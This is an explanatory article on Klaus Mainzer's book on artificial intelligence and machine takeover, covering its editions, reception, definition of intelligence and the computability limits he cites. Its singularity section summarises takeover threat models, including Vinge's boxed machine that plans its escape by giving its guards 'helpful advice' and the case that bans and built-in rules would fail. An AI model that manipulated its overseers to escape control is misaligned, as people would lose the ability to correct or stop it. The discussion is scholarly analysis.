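# Klaus Mainzer's "Künstliche Intelligenz – Wann übernehmen die Maschinen?" and its takeover scenarios

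## The book, its author, its editions and its readers

*Künstliche Intelligenz – Wann übernehmen die Maschinen?* ("Artificial Intelligence – When Do the Machines Take Over?") is a short German introduction to artificial intelligence (AI) by Klaus Mainzer, a philosopher of science at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Springer published the first edition in 2016 and an enlarged second in 2019. A third followed in 2026, and there are English and Chinese translations. The question in the title is about superintelligence, a hypothetical single or collective system that far exceeds human intelligence, and the singularity, the predicted moment from which AI improves itself and displaces humans as the leading intelligence.

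Mainzer (2016) briefly answers his title question in the introduction to *Künstliche Intelligenz*. He writes that even a superintelligence would be subject to the laws of logic, mathematics and physics, and that people should think hard about the purpose and benefit of AI before developing it. He calls this second point *Technikgestaltung* (technology design). His ethical standard for it is that AI must prove itself as a service (*Dienstleistung*) to people in society. He gives no date for a takeover in the preface or introduction.

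### The author

Mainzer, born in 1947, came to AI from mathematics and the philosophy of science. According to the author note on Springer's page for *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019), he studied mathematics, physics and philosophy at Münster, where he received a doctorate in philosophy in 1973 and then the habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship. He was a professor at Konstanz from 1981 to 1988, and also vice-rector for the last three of those years. He then spent two decades at Augsburg. In 2008 he moved to a chair of philosophy and philosophy of science at the Technical University of Munich, where he also directed the Carl von Linde-Akademie and, from 2012 to 2014, was founding director of the Munich Center for Technology in Society.

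Mainzer helped to found an institute for interdisciplinary informatics at Augsburg at the end of the 1990s. In the 2015 preface, he says that this institute and the Munich centre both serve the idea that nobody can judge what AI will do to society without first knowing the foundations of its algorithms. The book follows the same order, starting with logic and ending with the social questions.

Much of the material comes from Mainzer's earlier books. TUM's page on his publications, *Books*, goes back to *Thinking in Complexity* (1994), on how order emerges in systems with many interacting parts, which reached a fifth edition in 2007. He then wrote two books with Leon Chua, on cellular automata (grids of simple cells that change by fixed rules) and on the emergence of complex patterns. *Die Berechnung der Welt* ("The Computation of the World", 2014) dealt with big data. In it, Mainzer objected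 to research that settles for correlations and stops asking for reasons, and he later made the same objection to machine learning. He had also written a textbook on AI in 2003, which he cites for the definition of intelligence he uses in 2016.

Mainzer's service standard also predates the book. TUM's description of *Leben als Maschine?* ("Life as a Machine?", 2010) already includes the demand that engineers develop complex systems, from new micro-organisms to cognitive robots, as service providers to human beings. So Mainzer applied a standard he already held, rather than developing one in response to the superintelligence debate of the mid-2010s.

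### What the 2016 book covers

The book belongs to "Technik im Fokus" ("Technology in Focus"), a Springer series of compact introductions for general readers. Other volumes cover photovoltaics, hydrogen, glass and 3D printing. Titles in the series usually pair a plain subject with a catchy subtitle. The volume on complexity, for example, has a subtitle about why German trains never run on time. This pattern partly explains why an introduction to AI has a title about machines taking over.

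Mainzer opens with a story. A businessman wakes to the voice of Susanne, his smartphone assistant, who reminds him of an appointment in Frankfurt and of the exercise his doctor prescribed. His car drives him there while he reads the newspaper. The semiconductor plant he visits runs largely by itself and adjusts to customers' special orders. For a coming trip to Tokyo he wants to avoid the new robot hotels, because in private life he is "old-fashioned" enough to prefer human attention. Mainzer then comments that the technology was already feasible and that none of this is science fiction. The story sets the tone for most of the book, with machines doing much of the work and people still in control of them.

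After the introduction and a brief history, the chapters go through the branches of AI roughly in the order researchers began working on them. The third chapter is about logical reasoning, including automatic proofs and PROLOG and LISP, two programming languages from the early decades of AI. The next describes expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules and draw conclusions from it, as a doctor does in a diagnosis. The chapter on language starts with ELIZA, an early chat program that matched patterns of characters, and ends with the question of when a smartphone will understand its owner. Mainzer then turns to algorithms modelled on evolution and to neural networks, which are simplified models of the brain's nerve cells. Separate chapters cover robots and "intelligent infrastructures" such as self-driving traffic, power grids and networked factories.

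Only the tenth and last chapter covers superintelligence. Its four sections deal with neuromorphic computers (hardware modelled on the structure of the brain), the relation between natural and artificial intelligence, the singularity, and technology design. The table gives each chapter's page count in the first two editions, from the chapter's first page to the page before the next chapter, including reference lists.

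| Chapter | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is AI? | 6 | 6 |
| 2. Short history | 8 | 8 |
| 3. Logic and automatic proof | 28 | 28 |
| 4. Expert systems | 12 | 12 |
| 5. Language | 26 | 26 |
| 6. Evolutionary algorithms | 18 | 18 |
| 7. Neural networks | 40 | 40 |
| 8. Robots | 16 | 18 |
| 9. Infrastructures | 26 | 28 |
| 10. From natural intelligence to superintelligence? | 48 | 60 |
| *of which: singularity and superintelligence* | *10* | *11* |
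| 11. How safe is AI? | – | 22 |
| 12. AI and responsibility | – | 14 |
| **Total** | **228** | **280** |

The section on the singularity runs from page 206 to page 215, ten pages out of 228, or a little over 4 per cent. The section on automatic proofs is one and a half times as long, and the one on neural networks and their learning algorithms is twice as long. The singularity section and the pages on technology design, which contain Mainzer's reply to the takeover question, together make up roughly 9 per cent.

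The book is an introduction to AI that ends on the takeover question, so it probably has little room for worked-out scenarios with dates, a sequence of events and a mechanism by which machines gain power. The headings also suggest this. Mainzer presents the abilities of machines as plain statements ("Systems become experts", "Robots become social"), but puts a question mark on both the chapter on superintelligence and its section on the singularity.

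Ten pages can hold a good argument, and Mainzer would presumably answer that the earlier chapters are part of it. If the limits of a superintelligence follow from logic and mathematics, then the chapter on logic contains the main reasoning. But most of the book would read the same if it were titled "What Is AI?", the title of its first chapter.

### The later editions and the translations

Springer released the second edition as an e-book in December 2018 and in print in January 2019. It has 291 pages, up from 239 in the first. In a new preface to *Künstliche Intelligenz*, dated August 2018, Mainzer (2019) explains the additions. Chapter 10 has a new section on quantum computing because the technology was now foreseeable. Two new chapters cover safety and responsibility because these had become more prominent concerns. The first is on neural networks as black boxes, systems whose inner workings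 nobody can follow in detail. The last chapter is about AI in the global contest between political systems, including China's "social score", and about Europe's place in it.

Little else changed, judging by the page counts. Of the 52 additional pages, 47 belong to the quantum section and the two new chapters. The section on the singularity grew by one page. Chapters 1 to 8 begin on the same pages as in 2016, and the introduction is almost word for word the same. Mainzer may have altered sentences here and there, but he cannot have added much to the chapters on language and neural networks, the two fields that advanced fastest in those years. The second edition adds concerns about safety to an account of the technology from 2015.

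The English translation came out in October 2019 with a copyright date of 2020. Springer's page for Mainzer's *Artificial intelligence* (2019) lists 279 pages and the same twelve chapters. Mainzer rewrote the preface for this edition, and the new version, dated June 2019, goes further than the German one. In *Artificial intelligence*, Mainzer (2020) now calls the book a plea for certifying and verifying AI programs as well as for technology design. He complains that machine learning rests on statistical correlation and asks for systems that learn causes. He also warns that AI's energy use must not come at the expense of the environment. By then he was working on a roadmap for certifying AI with a group from the German economics ministry and DIN, the national standards body, which probably explains the change of emphasis.

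The English translation is rough, and some of its errors affect the argument, so the German is the better guide to Mainzer's view where the two differ. In the German introduction, automatic proofs help to *secure* computer programs, an early form of the book's later case for verification. In the English they "help save computer programs". Another error matters more for the takeover question. Mainzer reports that in Silicon Valley "there is already talk" of a collective superintelligence, without endorsing it. The translation has "We are already talking about a collective superintelligence", which wrongly includes him among the people talking about it.

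A Chinese edition followed from Tsinghua University Press in Beijing in 2022.

The European Academy of Sciences and Arts, of which Mainzer is president, announced his *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 3 August 2026 under an English title. This is the German third edition rather than a new translation, since the e-book has the ISBN that TUM gives for that edition. According to the description on TUM's page, AI is more than statistical optimisation of data and is beginning to explain and decide, to imitate the energy efficiency of the human brain and to combine with quantum computing.

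The book already covered energy and quantum computing. It had a section on neuromorphic computers in 2016 and has had one on quantum computers since the second edition. Mainzer has since written separate books on quantum computers (2020) and neuromorphic systems (2025), so he had plenty of newer material to draw on. The remark about explaining and deciding is a bigger step. In 2019 Mainzer was demanding systems that could explain causes, and the 2026 description presents them as arriving. It doesn't mention generative AI, although the description of another of his books from the same year mentions ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

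It is unclear whether the third edition keeps the chapters on safety and responsibility. TUM's entry for it lists eleven chapter titles, ending with superintelligence, but this list is weak evidence that Mainzer dropped those chapters. The same eleven titles appear in the library record for Mainzer's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2016), in a machine-generated list that does not match the ten chapters of the printed first edition. Most likely somebody carried old catalogue data forward. The description ends with a promise to show how people can shape AI to serve them, so at least the plea for technology design remains.

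### Readers and reviewers

By 2024 Springer had counted 257,000 accesses to the second edition on its platform, along with 49 citations. Altmetric, which scores the attention a publication gets in news, blogs and social media, gave it a 3, a very low score. These figures may well be higher now.

The first number looks large beside the other two, but it counts accesses rather than readers, and one person who opens several chapters may well count several times. University licences probably matter too. The library record for the first edition lists more than thirty German libraries offering the full text online, and a textbook that students can open free of charge through their library will collect accesses even if nobody writes about it. The little data on who these readers are fits this explanation. Altmetric found 33 readers for the history chapter of Mainzer's *Artificial intelligence*,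 and of the 24 whose status was known, 16 were students. More of them came from the social sciences than from engineering. This is a tiny sample from one chapter of the translation, so it supports only a guess that people use the book to learn about AI and that researchers do not argue over it much.

Signed reviews of the book are hard to find. TUM's page lists a review of Mainzer's 2010 book in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a leading German daily, but none of this one. The enthusiastic descriptions on the Springer, TUM and European Academy pages are publicity and are nearly identical.

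One independent review, Staskiv's *Evolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), is in Ukrainian. It discusses the English edition over five pages in a journal of Lviv Polytechnic, and was written under the supervision of a philosophy lecturer there. Staskiv praises the book for joining the history of AI to its philosophical side and finds it clear enough for readers outside the technical sciences. Staskiv reads Mainzer as arguing that society can integrate intelligent machines but will need a good deal of preparation first. Staskiv is less confident and doubts that Europeans are ready to live with robots as the Japanese do.

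Staskiv's review does little to test the book's argument. Most of it is summary, which is not always exact. At one point Staskiv replaces Mainzer's graded measure of intelligence with the much stronger idea of a system that can solve any task it is given. Staskiv worries about what would happen if machines began to act consciously and people could no longer control them, but does not discuss the section on the singularity or Mainzer's claim that logic, mathematics and physics would also constrain a superintelligence.

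## How Mainzer defines intelligence and what a takeover could mean

Mainzer explains what makes a machine intelligent on the second page of the introduction, since he has to settle this before asking when machines take over. AI researchers have traditionally described their field as the simulation of intelligent human thought and action. Mainzer objects that nobody has defined "intelligent human thinking" or "action", so the description explains one unclear term with another. It also measures intelligence against humans, although evolution has produced many organisms with different degrees of intelligence. And much technology already runs parts of our civilisation independently and efficiently, but often not as a person would.

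Mainzer's alternative starts from Einstein's remark that time is what a clock measures. He wants a definition that does not depend on human beings and refers to measurable properties of systems. Under his working definition, a system is intelligent if it can solve problems independently and efficiently. Its degree of intelligence depends on its independence, the complexity of the problem and the efficiency of its method.

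Mainzer argues that a machine can be intelligent in its own right even though people build it and set it going, because human intelligence "did not fall from the sky" either. Evolution produced it over millions of years, partly by chance, and left people with a mixture of more and less efficient abilities. Machines already surpass people in some of these abilities, such as speed of calculation and storage, without needing consciousness. Mainzer compares this with flight, where engineers succeeded only once they understood aerodynamics and built machines that evolution never produced, such as jet aircraft.

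### Applying the definition

A driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane has a low degree of intelligence, because it solves a small problem and needs a driver to watch it and step in when it fails. A self-driving car has to reach a stated destination, which means staying in lane and also coping with junctions, roadworks and other drivers. Mainzer says its degree of intelligence depends on how independently and efficiently it gets there, and that engineers have defined the degrees of independence exactly. He probably means scales like the one from the engineering association SAE International, which runs from level 0, where the driver does everything, to level 5, where the car never needs a driver.

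The self-organising factory is a less familiar case, in which machines and products exchange data over a network and organise production and distribution largely without people. Mainzer compares this to the swarm intelligence of an animal population, which comes from many organisms acting together. He concludes that the factory as a whole is intelligent under his definition, even if no single machine in it is clever.

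Mainzer gives no formula for combining independence, complexity and efficiency into one number, so one system clearly ranks above another only if it is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. The self-driving car ranks above the lane-keeping system because it does everything the simpler system does and needs less help. Most comparisons are harder, and if each system is ahead on a different measure, the definition doesn't determine which is more intelligent.

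Mainzer writes that brains work far more efficiently than "energy-guzzling" supercomputers, while computers are ahead on speed and storage. The science journalist Manuela Lenzen (2016) writes in *Computer, klüger als der Mensch?* that the brain runs on 20 watts, while a supercomputer uses as much electricity as a small town. Nobody can say which is more intelligent overall without first deciding how much energy a gain in speed is worth.

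The definition also leaves out range. Complexity is a property of the problem, so a system's intelligence is measured at a particular task. A program that plays Go better than any human scores very high at Go, and its inability to do anything else does not lower that score. Superintelligence, however, usually means outperforming people at nearly everything. The term also reintroduces the comparison with humans, since "super" here means above the human level.

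Mainzer's definition leaves out the choice of goals, which is probably its most important omission for a book about takeover. The car in his example drives independently to a destination that somebody has given it. A car that picked its own destination would be a very different machine, but it could have the same degree of intelligence under this definition.

In an essay for Heichele's collection *Mensch – Natur – Technik* (2020), Mainzer calls his definition of intelligence provisional and invites anyone who finds the criteria insufficient to add to them. That is reasonable for a definition meant to cover the field of AI as it exists. But a useful machine differs from one that could take control in its range and choice of goals, so the definition alone is not enough to determine what a takeover would be.

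### Handing over tasks

The German verb in the title, *übernehmen*, can mean seizing control, but it is also the ordinary word for taking on a job, and Mainzer often uses it that way. In *Grenzen der KI* (2025), an essay on the limits of AI, he writes that programs take over a mathematician's work of proving. He also writes that conversation and culture rest largely on reproducing and recombining patterns, and that machines can mostly take over this work too.

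The 2016 book opens with a story about this kind of takeover. The businessman's watch shows his blood pressure and blood values, and he admits that Susanne is right about the exercise. On the motorway, his car steers round a construction vehicle, keeps to the rules and still makes better progress than some of the stressed drivers around it. He reflects that people are simply chaotic systems. Susanne then filters market profiles for his products from a mass of data.

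He no longer does these things himself, and he has given up a little of the judgement about what needs doing. He still chooses where to go and what to ask for. He can take tasks back, as he does when he asks for a hotel with human staff, although he notes that this will cost more. Mainzer's comment that all of this was technically feasible is a bit generous for 2016. Nobody could then buy a car that would drive to Frankfurt while its owner read the newspaper, so "feasible" must mean something like "engineers know how to build it".

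Taking tasks back from machines gets harder when the tasks belong to a network that many people rely on. In the 2015 preface, Mainzer says that nobody could cope with the data from billions of sensors and connected devices without machine-learning algorithms. A traveller can turn down a robot hotel, but a country that depends on software to balance its power grid cannot easily go back to doing it by hand. People would still have the legal right to switch the software off, but exercising that right would become harder and harder.

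Speed is a further obstacle. In the essay in Heichele's collection, Mainzer discusses Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University that beat people at poker in 2017. Many people had thought that poker took human intuition, because players have to decide without seeing their opponents' cards. Libratus practised by playing millions of hands against itself. Mainzer argues that human intuition also comes from past experience, only much less of it, so software of this kind could spread to decisions in engineering, business and politics. These decisions could then take milliseconds, as they already do in high-speed share trading, which is too fast for any human brain to follow.

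This seems to mechanise more than labour, because a person who formally supervises such a system has no time to disagree with it. People could still take back control by slowing the system down, as an exchange can do with trading, but they would lose the advantage they installed it for. This kind of takeover does not require a machine to want power or to be better than people at everything.

### Simulating the brain

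Mainzer also asks in the introduction whether neuromorphic computers will be able to simulate the human brain completely. In this scenario, machines would acquire human mental abilities together, by copying the brain.

The neuroinformatics researcher Helge Ritter of Bielefeld University gives a rough calculation in Lenzen's article. The fastest computer at the time, in China, managed about 3 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per second. If the brain has some 20 billion nerve cells, that makes

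3 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.5 million operations per second for each cell.

Ritter thinks this should in principle be enough, even though each impulse in the brain reaches thousands of other cells. He says we still lack detailed knowledge of how the brain works.

The calculation assumes that a nerve cell is a fairly simple device, and researchers have long disagreed about that. At a workshop in 1992, some participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more than most people believe, in which case those computers might have fallen short by a factor of ten billion.

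Even a perfect simulation would be just one more mind, running on hardware that somebody owns and can switch off, so it would not amount to a takeover. It could displace people only if its owners copied it in large numbers, ran it faster than a brain or put it in charge of something. The handover would happen through those decisions, which people could reverse as long as they controlled the hardware.

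Mainzer gives reasons to expect less from this route. He says in the introduction that models of the brain may be interesting for technology but need not be, since engineers often find solutions that owe nothing to nature. He is blunter in Lenzen's article, where he says that a few years earlier he had thought scientists might one day describe the brain in equations and solve them to predict what people will do. "We no longer need these equations," he says, because algorithms can find the patterns in people's behaviour from large amounts of data. He calls this frightening. So by early 2016 he thought machines could gain a worrying power over people, the ability to predict them, without anyone simulating a brain.

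### The singularity

The most dramatic possibility is the singularity. Mainzer attributes both this idea and the talk of a collective superintelligence to Silicon Valley, where people believe they can predict when the singularity will come. The introduction names none of the writers behind the idea and cites only Mainzer's own 2003 textbook and the website of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence.

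The core of the argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could then design one better still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

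Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quotes this passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and says that Good missed its most disturbing consequence, which is that such a machine would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Vinge thinks computers might "wake up", as might large networks together with their users, or people might become superhumanly intelligent through close links with computers or through biology. A network that wakes up seems very similar to the collective superintelligence that Mainzer mentions. Mainzer's definition would cover such a network, since he allows that a factory or a swarm can be intelligent as a whole.

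Vinge does not think people could take back control. He argues that laws against building such machines would fail because every advance in automation brings a military or economic advantage, so a ban only ensures that someone else builds them first. Locking the machine up would fail too. Vinge compares it to a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have ten years to plan for every five minutes of the guards' time, and could surely come up with "helpful advice" that also led to freedom. Strict built-in rules would make the machine less capable than its rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

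According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" holds that technological progress is exponential, and that people underestimate what is coming because they expect the recent pace to continue. Kurzweil concludes from this that the singularity is inevitable and near. Mainzer also invokes exponential growth, saying in the preface that learning algorithms keep getting more powerful as computing capacity grows with Moore's law. But he does not infer a singularity from it, and argues that faster computers do not change the logical and mathematical limits of computation.

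The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligenz* (German edition 2014) is mainly about what happens afterwards. A machine that surpassed people in almost every field would be enormously powerful and very hard to control. Humanity's future would then probably depend on it, much as the future of gorillas now depends on people.

Good's argument and Kurzweil's can fail independently. Good's feedback loop has no timetable, and it could stall if each improvement is harder to find than the one before. Vinge describes roughly this outcome, in which hardware stops improving because nobody manages to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Kurzweil's curve does have a timetable, but a steady rise in computing power alone does not show that machines have begun to design their successors.

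Good assumed a machine that outdoes people at everything, but in Mainzer's terms, the loop needs a high degree of intelligence at only one problem, building better AI. How much of that research machines can do independently therefore matters more than whether a computer matches the brain overall. Mainzer does not apply his definition this way in the introduction.

*Intelligenzexplosion* (2016) asks what would motivate a machine to develop itself further, and whether this would require consciousness. It may not, because people could give a machine the goal of improving AI, just as they give a car a destination. But people would then be the ones starting the process, and they could decide against it. Vinge similarly concedes that people still set the initial conditions.

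### What Mainzer expects, and when

Lenzen's article appeared in the magazine *Psychologie Heute* in January 2016, a few months after Mainzer signed the preface to his book. The article quotes Mainzer alongside Ritter and others, but the passages on the singularity and on Bostrom are Lenzen's, not Mainzer's. Lenzen also draws the conclusion that people should fear the rule of algorithms more than that of fighting robots.

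Ritter calls machines breaking away from human control a fantasy for now, though not impossible. He says a fly trapped in his laboratory would still be the most complex creature in the room. But he firmly expects machines to become more intelligent than people, and compares the belief that evolution ends with us to the medieval belief that we are at the centre of the world. Lenzen reports that Mainzer shares this expectation and quotes him: "I believe everyone who knows the technology comes to this conclusion."

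This claim is stronger than anything in the book's preface or introduction, and it fits a little awkwardly with his definition, because if there is no such thing as "the" intelligence, machines cannot simply become more intelligent than people. He presumably means that they will outperform people on more and more kinds of problem. He does not say that they will start improving themselves or take control.

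Ritter and Mainzer differ over how worried to be. Ritter imagines a kind of hybrid society of people and machines that might handle problems such as climate change better than people do alone, and says that superintelligences would then be a great gain. Mainzer wants people to take their responsibility seriously and keep the algorithms under control "before the development blows up in our faces". He evidently thinks people can control them but could lose that control.

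Mainzer attaches no dates to his remarks in the article. Proponents of the singularity have been much less cautious. Good thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and Kurzweil has long named 2045.

For a gradual takeover, though, Mainzer comes close to answering the question in his title. He opens the 2015 preface by saying that AI has long dominated our lives without many people noticing. In the 2020 essay, he asks whether we are not already at the start of an epoch in which AI increasingly determines the planet's fate on its own.

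## Why Mainzer holds that a superintelligence would still have limits

Mainzer expects machines to outperform people on more and more kinds of problem, but he thinks logic will still limit what any machine can do. In the 2015 preface, he calls it a surprising and essential insight of the book that supercomputers, however fast, change nothing about the logical and mathematical foundations that human intelligence has proved. In the introduction, he says that a superintelligence would also be bound by these foundations and by the laws of physics. He doesn't name a theorem in either passage, but he discusses the relevant ones in two essays, from 2020 and 2025.

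Both essays start from Alan Turing's 1936 definition of a computer. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads, prints and erases symbols on an unlimited tape, following simple rules. The logician Alonzo Church proposed that a machine of this kind can carry out any algorithm. In the 2020 essay for Heichele's collection, Mainzer calls this the only axiom computer science needs beyond those of mathematics. He finds it astonishing that a Turing machine can still simulate every laptop, smartphone and supercomputer. A faster computer only carries out the same steps sooner. So if a superintelligence is a program on a digital computer, it cannot solve problems that no program can solve.

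Mainzer's argument depends on Church's thesis, which is not a theorem because "algorithm" in the everyday sense has no exact definition. Without the thesis, a limit on Turing machines would not be a limit on all machines, which matters when he turns to analogue computing.

### Problems that no program can solve

The standard example is the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever, and it would be useful to have one program that could tell which is which, for any program and any input. Turing's work shows that there cannot be one. The usual proof assumes that it exists and derives a contradiction:

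1. Suppose a program H takes the text of any program, together with any input, and always outputs the correct verdict, "halts" or "runs forever".
2. Use H to build another program, D. Given the text of a program, D runs H to find out whether that program would halt with its own text as input. If the verdict is "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If the verdict is "runs forever", D stops.
3. Now run D on its own text. If H's verdict is "halts", D loops forever, and if it is "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

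The proof does not depend on speed, memory or who wrote H, so a superintelligence could not write H either. In *Grenzen der KI* (2025), Mainzer reaches the same result using a real number that no program can compute, then uses that result to explain Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Suppose a formal system could prove every mathematical truth and nothing false. A computer could then determine whether any program halts by listing the system's proofs until it found one that gave the answer. No computer can do this for every program, so no such system exists.

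The result rules out only a single method that can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. A good programmer can often tell this for a particular program, and a better machine could do so for many more. The result is also less reassuring than it looks, because the people who want to check a machine have no general test for what it will do, just as the machine has no general test for what a successor it designs will do.

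### Problems that take too long

Many problems are solvable in principle but take too many steps. Suppose one method needs n² steps for a problem with n items and another needs 2ⁿ. At n = 100, the first takes 10,000 steps and the other about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The Chinese supercomputer in Ritter's calculation, which performs 3 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, would need about 1.3 million years for the 2ⁿ method. A computer a thousand times as fast would cut this to 1,300 years, but adding ten items would bring it back to 1.3 million, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. This example probably best illustrates Mainzer's remark about fast supercomputers.

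P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps, such as n² or n³ for a problem of size n. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can *check* a proposed solution that quickly. One example is the logic problem 3-SAT, which has n statements, each true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to find out whether all the conditions can hold together. Checking one assignment is easy, but there are 2ⁿ assignments to try. 3-SAT is "NP-complete", so a polynomial method for it would give one for every problem in NP.

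Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different and that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. So this limit is partly a conjecture, unlike the undecidability of the halting problem, which has been proved. Some limits of this kind have also been proved. For instance, no polynomial method can decide who wins from any given position in chess on an n × n board.

Even a proved limit of this kind concerns exact answers in the worst case, and machines often do well without exact answers. In the 2020 essay in Heichele's collection, Mainzer describes how the poker program Libratus temporarily cut off badly performing branches of the game tree so that it did not have to search every possible move. AlphaGo, the Google program that beat human champions at Go in 2016, improved by playing thousands of games against itself. Both programs beat the best human players without searching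 every possible move, which humans cannot do either.

### Energy and the laws of physics

Energy is the physical limit that comes up most often in Mainzer's work. The Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2 drew about 18 megawatts, enough to power about 900,000 brains at the 20 watts Lenzen gives for each. Under Mainzer's definition of intelligence, this difference counts heavily against the supercomputer.

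But this gap comes from engineering, not from a law of physics. Frontier, the American machine that became the world's fastest in 2022, does more than 25 times as many operations per watt as Tianhe-2. The brain runs on 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence at that power, and no known law makes the brain the most efficient design possible. Physical limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit (about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature), still leave a lot of room to improve on today's chips.

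The need for electricity may matter more for control. A machine that uses as much power as a small town is hard to hide, and people can cut off its power unless they depend on the machine to run the grid.

### Does the conclusion follow?

All these limits apply to people too. No human can solve the halting problem for every program or try 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and the brain obeys the same physics as a chip. Because people and machines share these limits, the limits are not evidence of which is more capable.

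Mainzer's argument rules out a machine that could answer every question and predict everything, but not one that is better than people at research, strategy or persuasion, and such a machine would be enough to displace them.

Others have tried to draw a stronger conclusion from mathematics. *A computability argument against superintelligence* (Wiedermann, 2012) describes an infinite hierarchy of cognitive systems, ordered by what they can compute. Some levels are above the human one, so an argument against superintelligence needs a further reason why no machine could reach them. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith go further and argue that mathematics rules out even human-level AI and that the widespread fear of it is based on an error. If they were right, the answer to Mainzer's title question would be "never". Mainzer cannot use this argument, because he told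 Lenzen that he expects machines to become more intelligent than people.

The best defense of Mainzer is that he is attacking the belief in an unlimited intelligence, not arguing that people will stay ahead. Right after saying that a superintelligence would be subject to logic, mathematics and physics, he writes that we *therefore* need basic research across disciplines, so that the algorithms do not get out of hand. That would be an odd thing to add if he thought the limits made us safe. He makes the link to control more explicit in Heichele's collection, where he says that if researchers can work out the mathematical foundations of machine learning, including its range and limits, the technology built on them becomes easier to control.

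This is a more reasonable position, but it makes the argument against the singularity much weaker. Kurzweil already accepts that physics limits computation, but he thinks the limits are high enough for machines to become trillions of trillions of times more powerful than all of human civilisation. Good's intelligence explosion does not need an unlimited machine either.

Complexity could still slow such an explosion. If each improvement took twice as much computation as the last, even exponentially growing computing power would produce only steady progress. This would delay a takeover, but machines that improved steadily from just below the human level would still eventually surpass it.

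### What quantum computers change

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Describing the state of n qubits takes up to 2ⁿ numbers, but measuring them gives only n ordinary bits, so the machine cannot be used to do 2ⁿ calculations at once and read off all the answers. An ordinary computer can simulate the whole process by keeping track of the 2ⁿ numbers. This is usually far too slow to be practical, but it means that quantum computers can compute only what is Turing-computable.

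Quantum computers can solve some problems faster than ordinary computers. They could factor large numbers into primes in polynomial time, which no known method for ordinary computers does. A blind search through 2ⁿ possibilities would take them only about 2ⁿᐟ² steps. At n = 100, this reduces 10³⁰ steps to about 10¹⁵, but at n = 200 the search again takes about 10³⁰ steps.

Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, apply this to the hope that quantum hardware will bring about an intelligence explosion when transistors stop shrinking. They argue that quantum computers cannot perform "hypercomputation", which means solving problems that no Turing machine can solve. A finite space can hold only finite information, and even the information in a quantum state is only partly accessible.

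Grabowska and Gunia are less convincing when they conclude that quantum technology offers no clear path to superintelligence. A machine does not need hypercomputation to outdo people, since people presumably do not hypercompute either. The two also consider whether quantum computers could help just by speeding up existing AI, but they see no evidence that the algorithms of 2024 were close to general intelligence. Progress since then has made that judgement harder to defend.

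In *Superintelligenz durch Quantencomputer?* (2024), Mainzer raises the same question and ends by asking how "quantum brains" would work. In his other recent work, he tends to blur the distinction between speed and computability. In the 2025 essay, he says it is provable that quantum computers can solve problems in polynomial time that classical machines cannot. For factoring, the quantum method is provably fast, but nobody has proved that a fast classical method is impossible.

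### Analogue computing and the 2025 book

Mainzer's *Artificial Intelligence of Neuromorphic Systems* (2025) creates a bigger problem for his argument. The description on TUM's page links brain-like hardware to analogue computing, which "theoretically overcomes the limits of digital Turing computability". If so, a superintelligence on such hardware could solve problems that he earlier argued no machine could solve. The description also places quantum computing beyond the Turing limits, which is, strictly speaking, wrong.

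Mainzer explains the idea in the 2025 essay. Digital computers work with whole numbers and fractions, and they can only approximate a real number with infinitely many decimal places. An analogue computer represents a quantity directly, for instance as a voltage, so in theory it can hold the complete number. He then compares neural networks by the numbers they use as weights, the strengths of the connections between artificial nerve cells:

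| Weights | What the network can recognise |
|---|---|
| Whole numbers | The same simple languages as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states |
| Fractions | The same languages as a Turing machine |
| Real numbers | The same languages, in polynomial time, as a Turing machine with an "oracle" that supplies answers it cannot compute |

The last row is a proven theorem, but the extra power comes from the infinitely many digits of a real number. One weight could contain the solution to the halting problem, with a 1 in the hundredth binary place if the hundredth program halts and a 0 if it does not. The network would only have to read off the answers, but somebody would already have to know them to set the weight correctly.

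Real devices also have noise. To read the hundredth binary place of a voltage, an engineer would need to measure it to one part in 10³⁰. A very good instrument might be accurate to one part in a million, or about twenty binary places, and any digits beyond that are random fluctuation. A weight with twenty reliable places is a fraction, and Mainzer treats networks with fractional weights as equivalent to Turing machines. Grabowska and Gunia's point about finite space also applies, because no physical component can store infinitely many digits.

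Mainzer also contrasts Gödel's proof that some sets of whole numbers are undecidable with Alfred Tarski's 1951 result that the corresponding sets of real numbers are decidable. Tarski's result gives analogue computers little advantage, since his method is an ordinary algorithm that a digital computer can run. Mainzer says that analogue machine learning has much more potential in a more practical area, medical imaging, where a computer must work out the shape of an organ from a scanner's measurements. That may be true, but hospitals already use digital computers for this, and approximate solutions are often good enough.

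Mainzer qualifies the claim with "theoretically" and lists building the hardware as a separate task. But the essay's abstract says that memristive systems, whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has passed through them, make it possible to put the theory into practice. Noise and finite precision make this very doubtful for anything beyond the Turing limit.

Even if somebody did build such a machine, logic would still limit it. It could solve the halting problem for ordinary programs but not for machines of its own kind, because the proof about H and D also works for machines with an oracle. Mainzer could therefore keep his general claim that a superintelligence obeys logic, but he could no longer cite the halting problem for ordinary programs as something it cannot solve.

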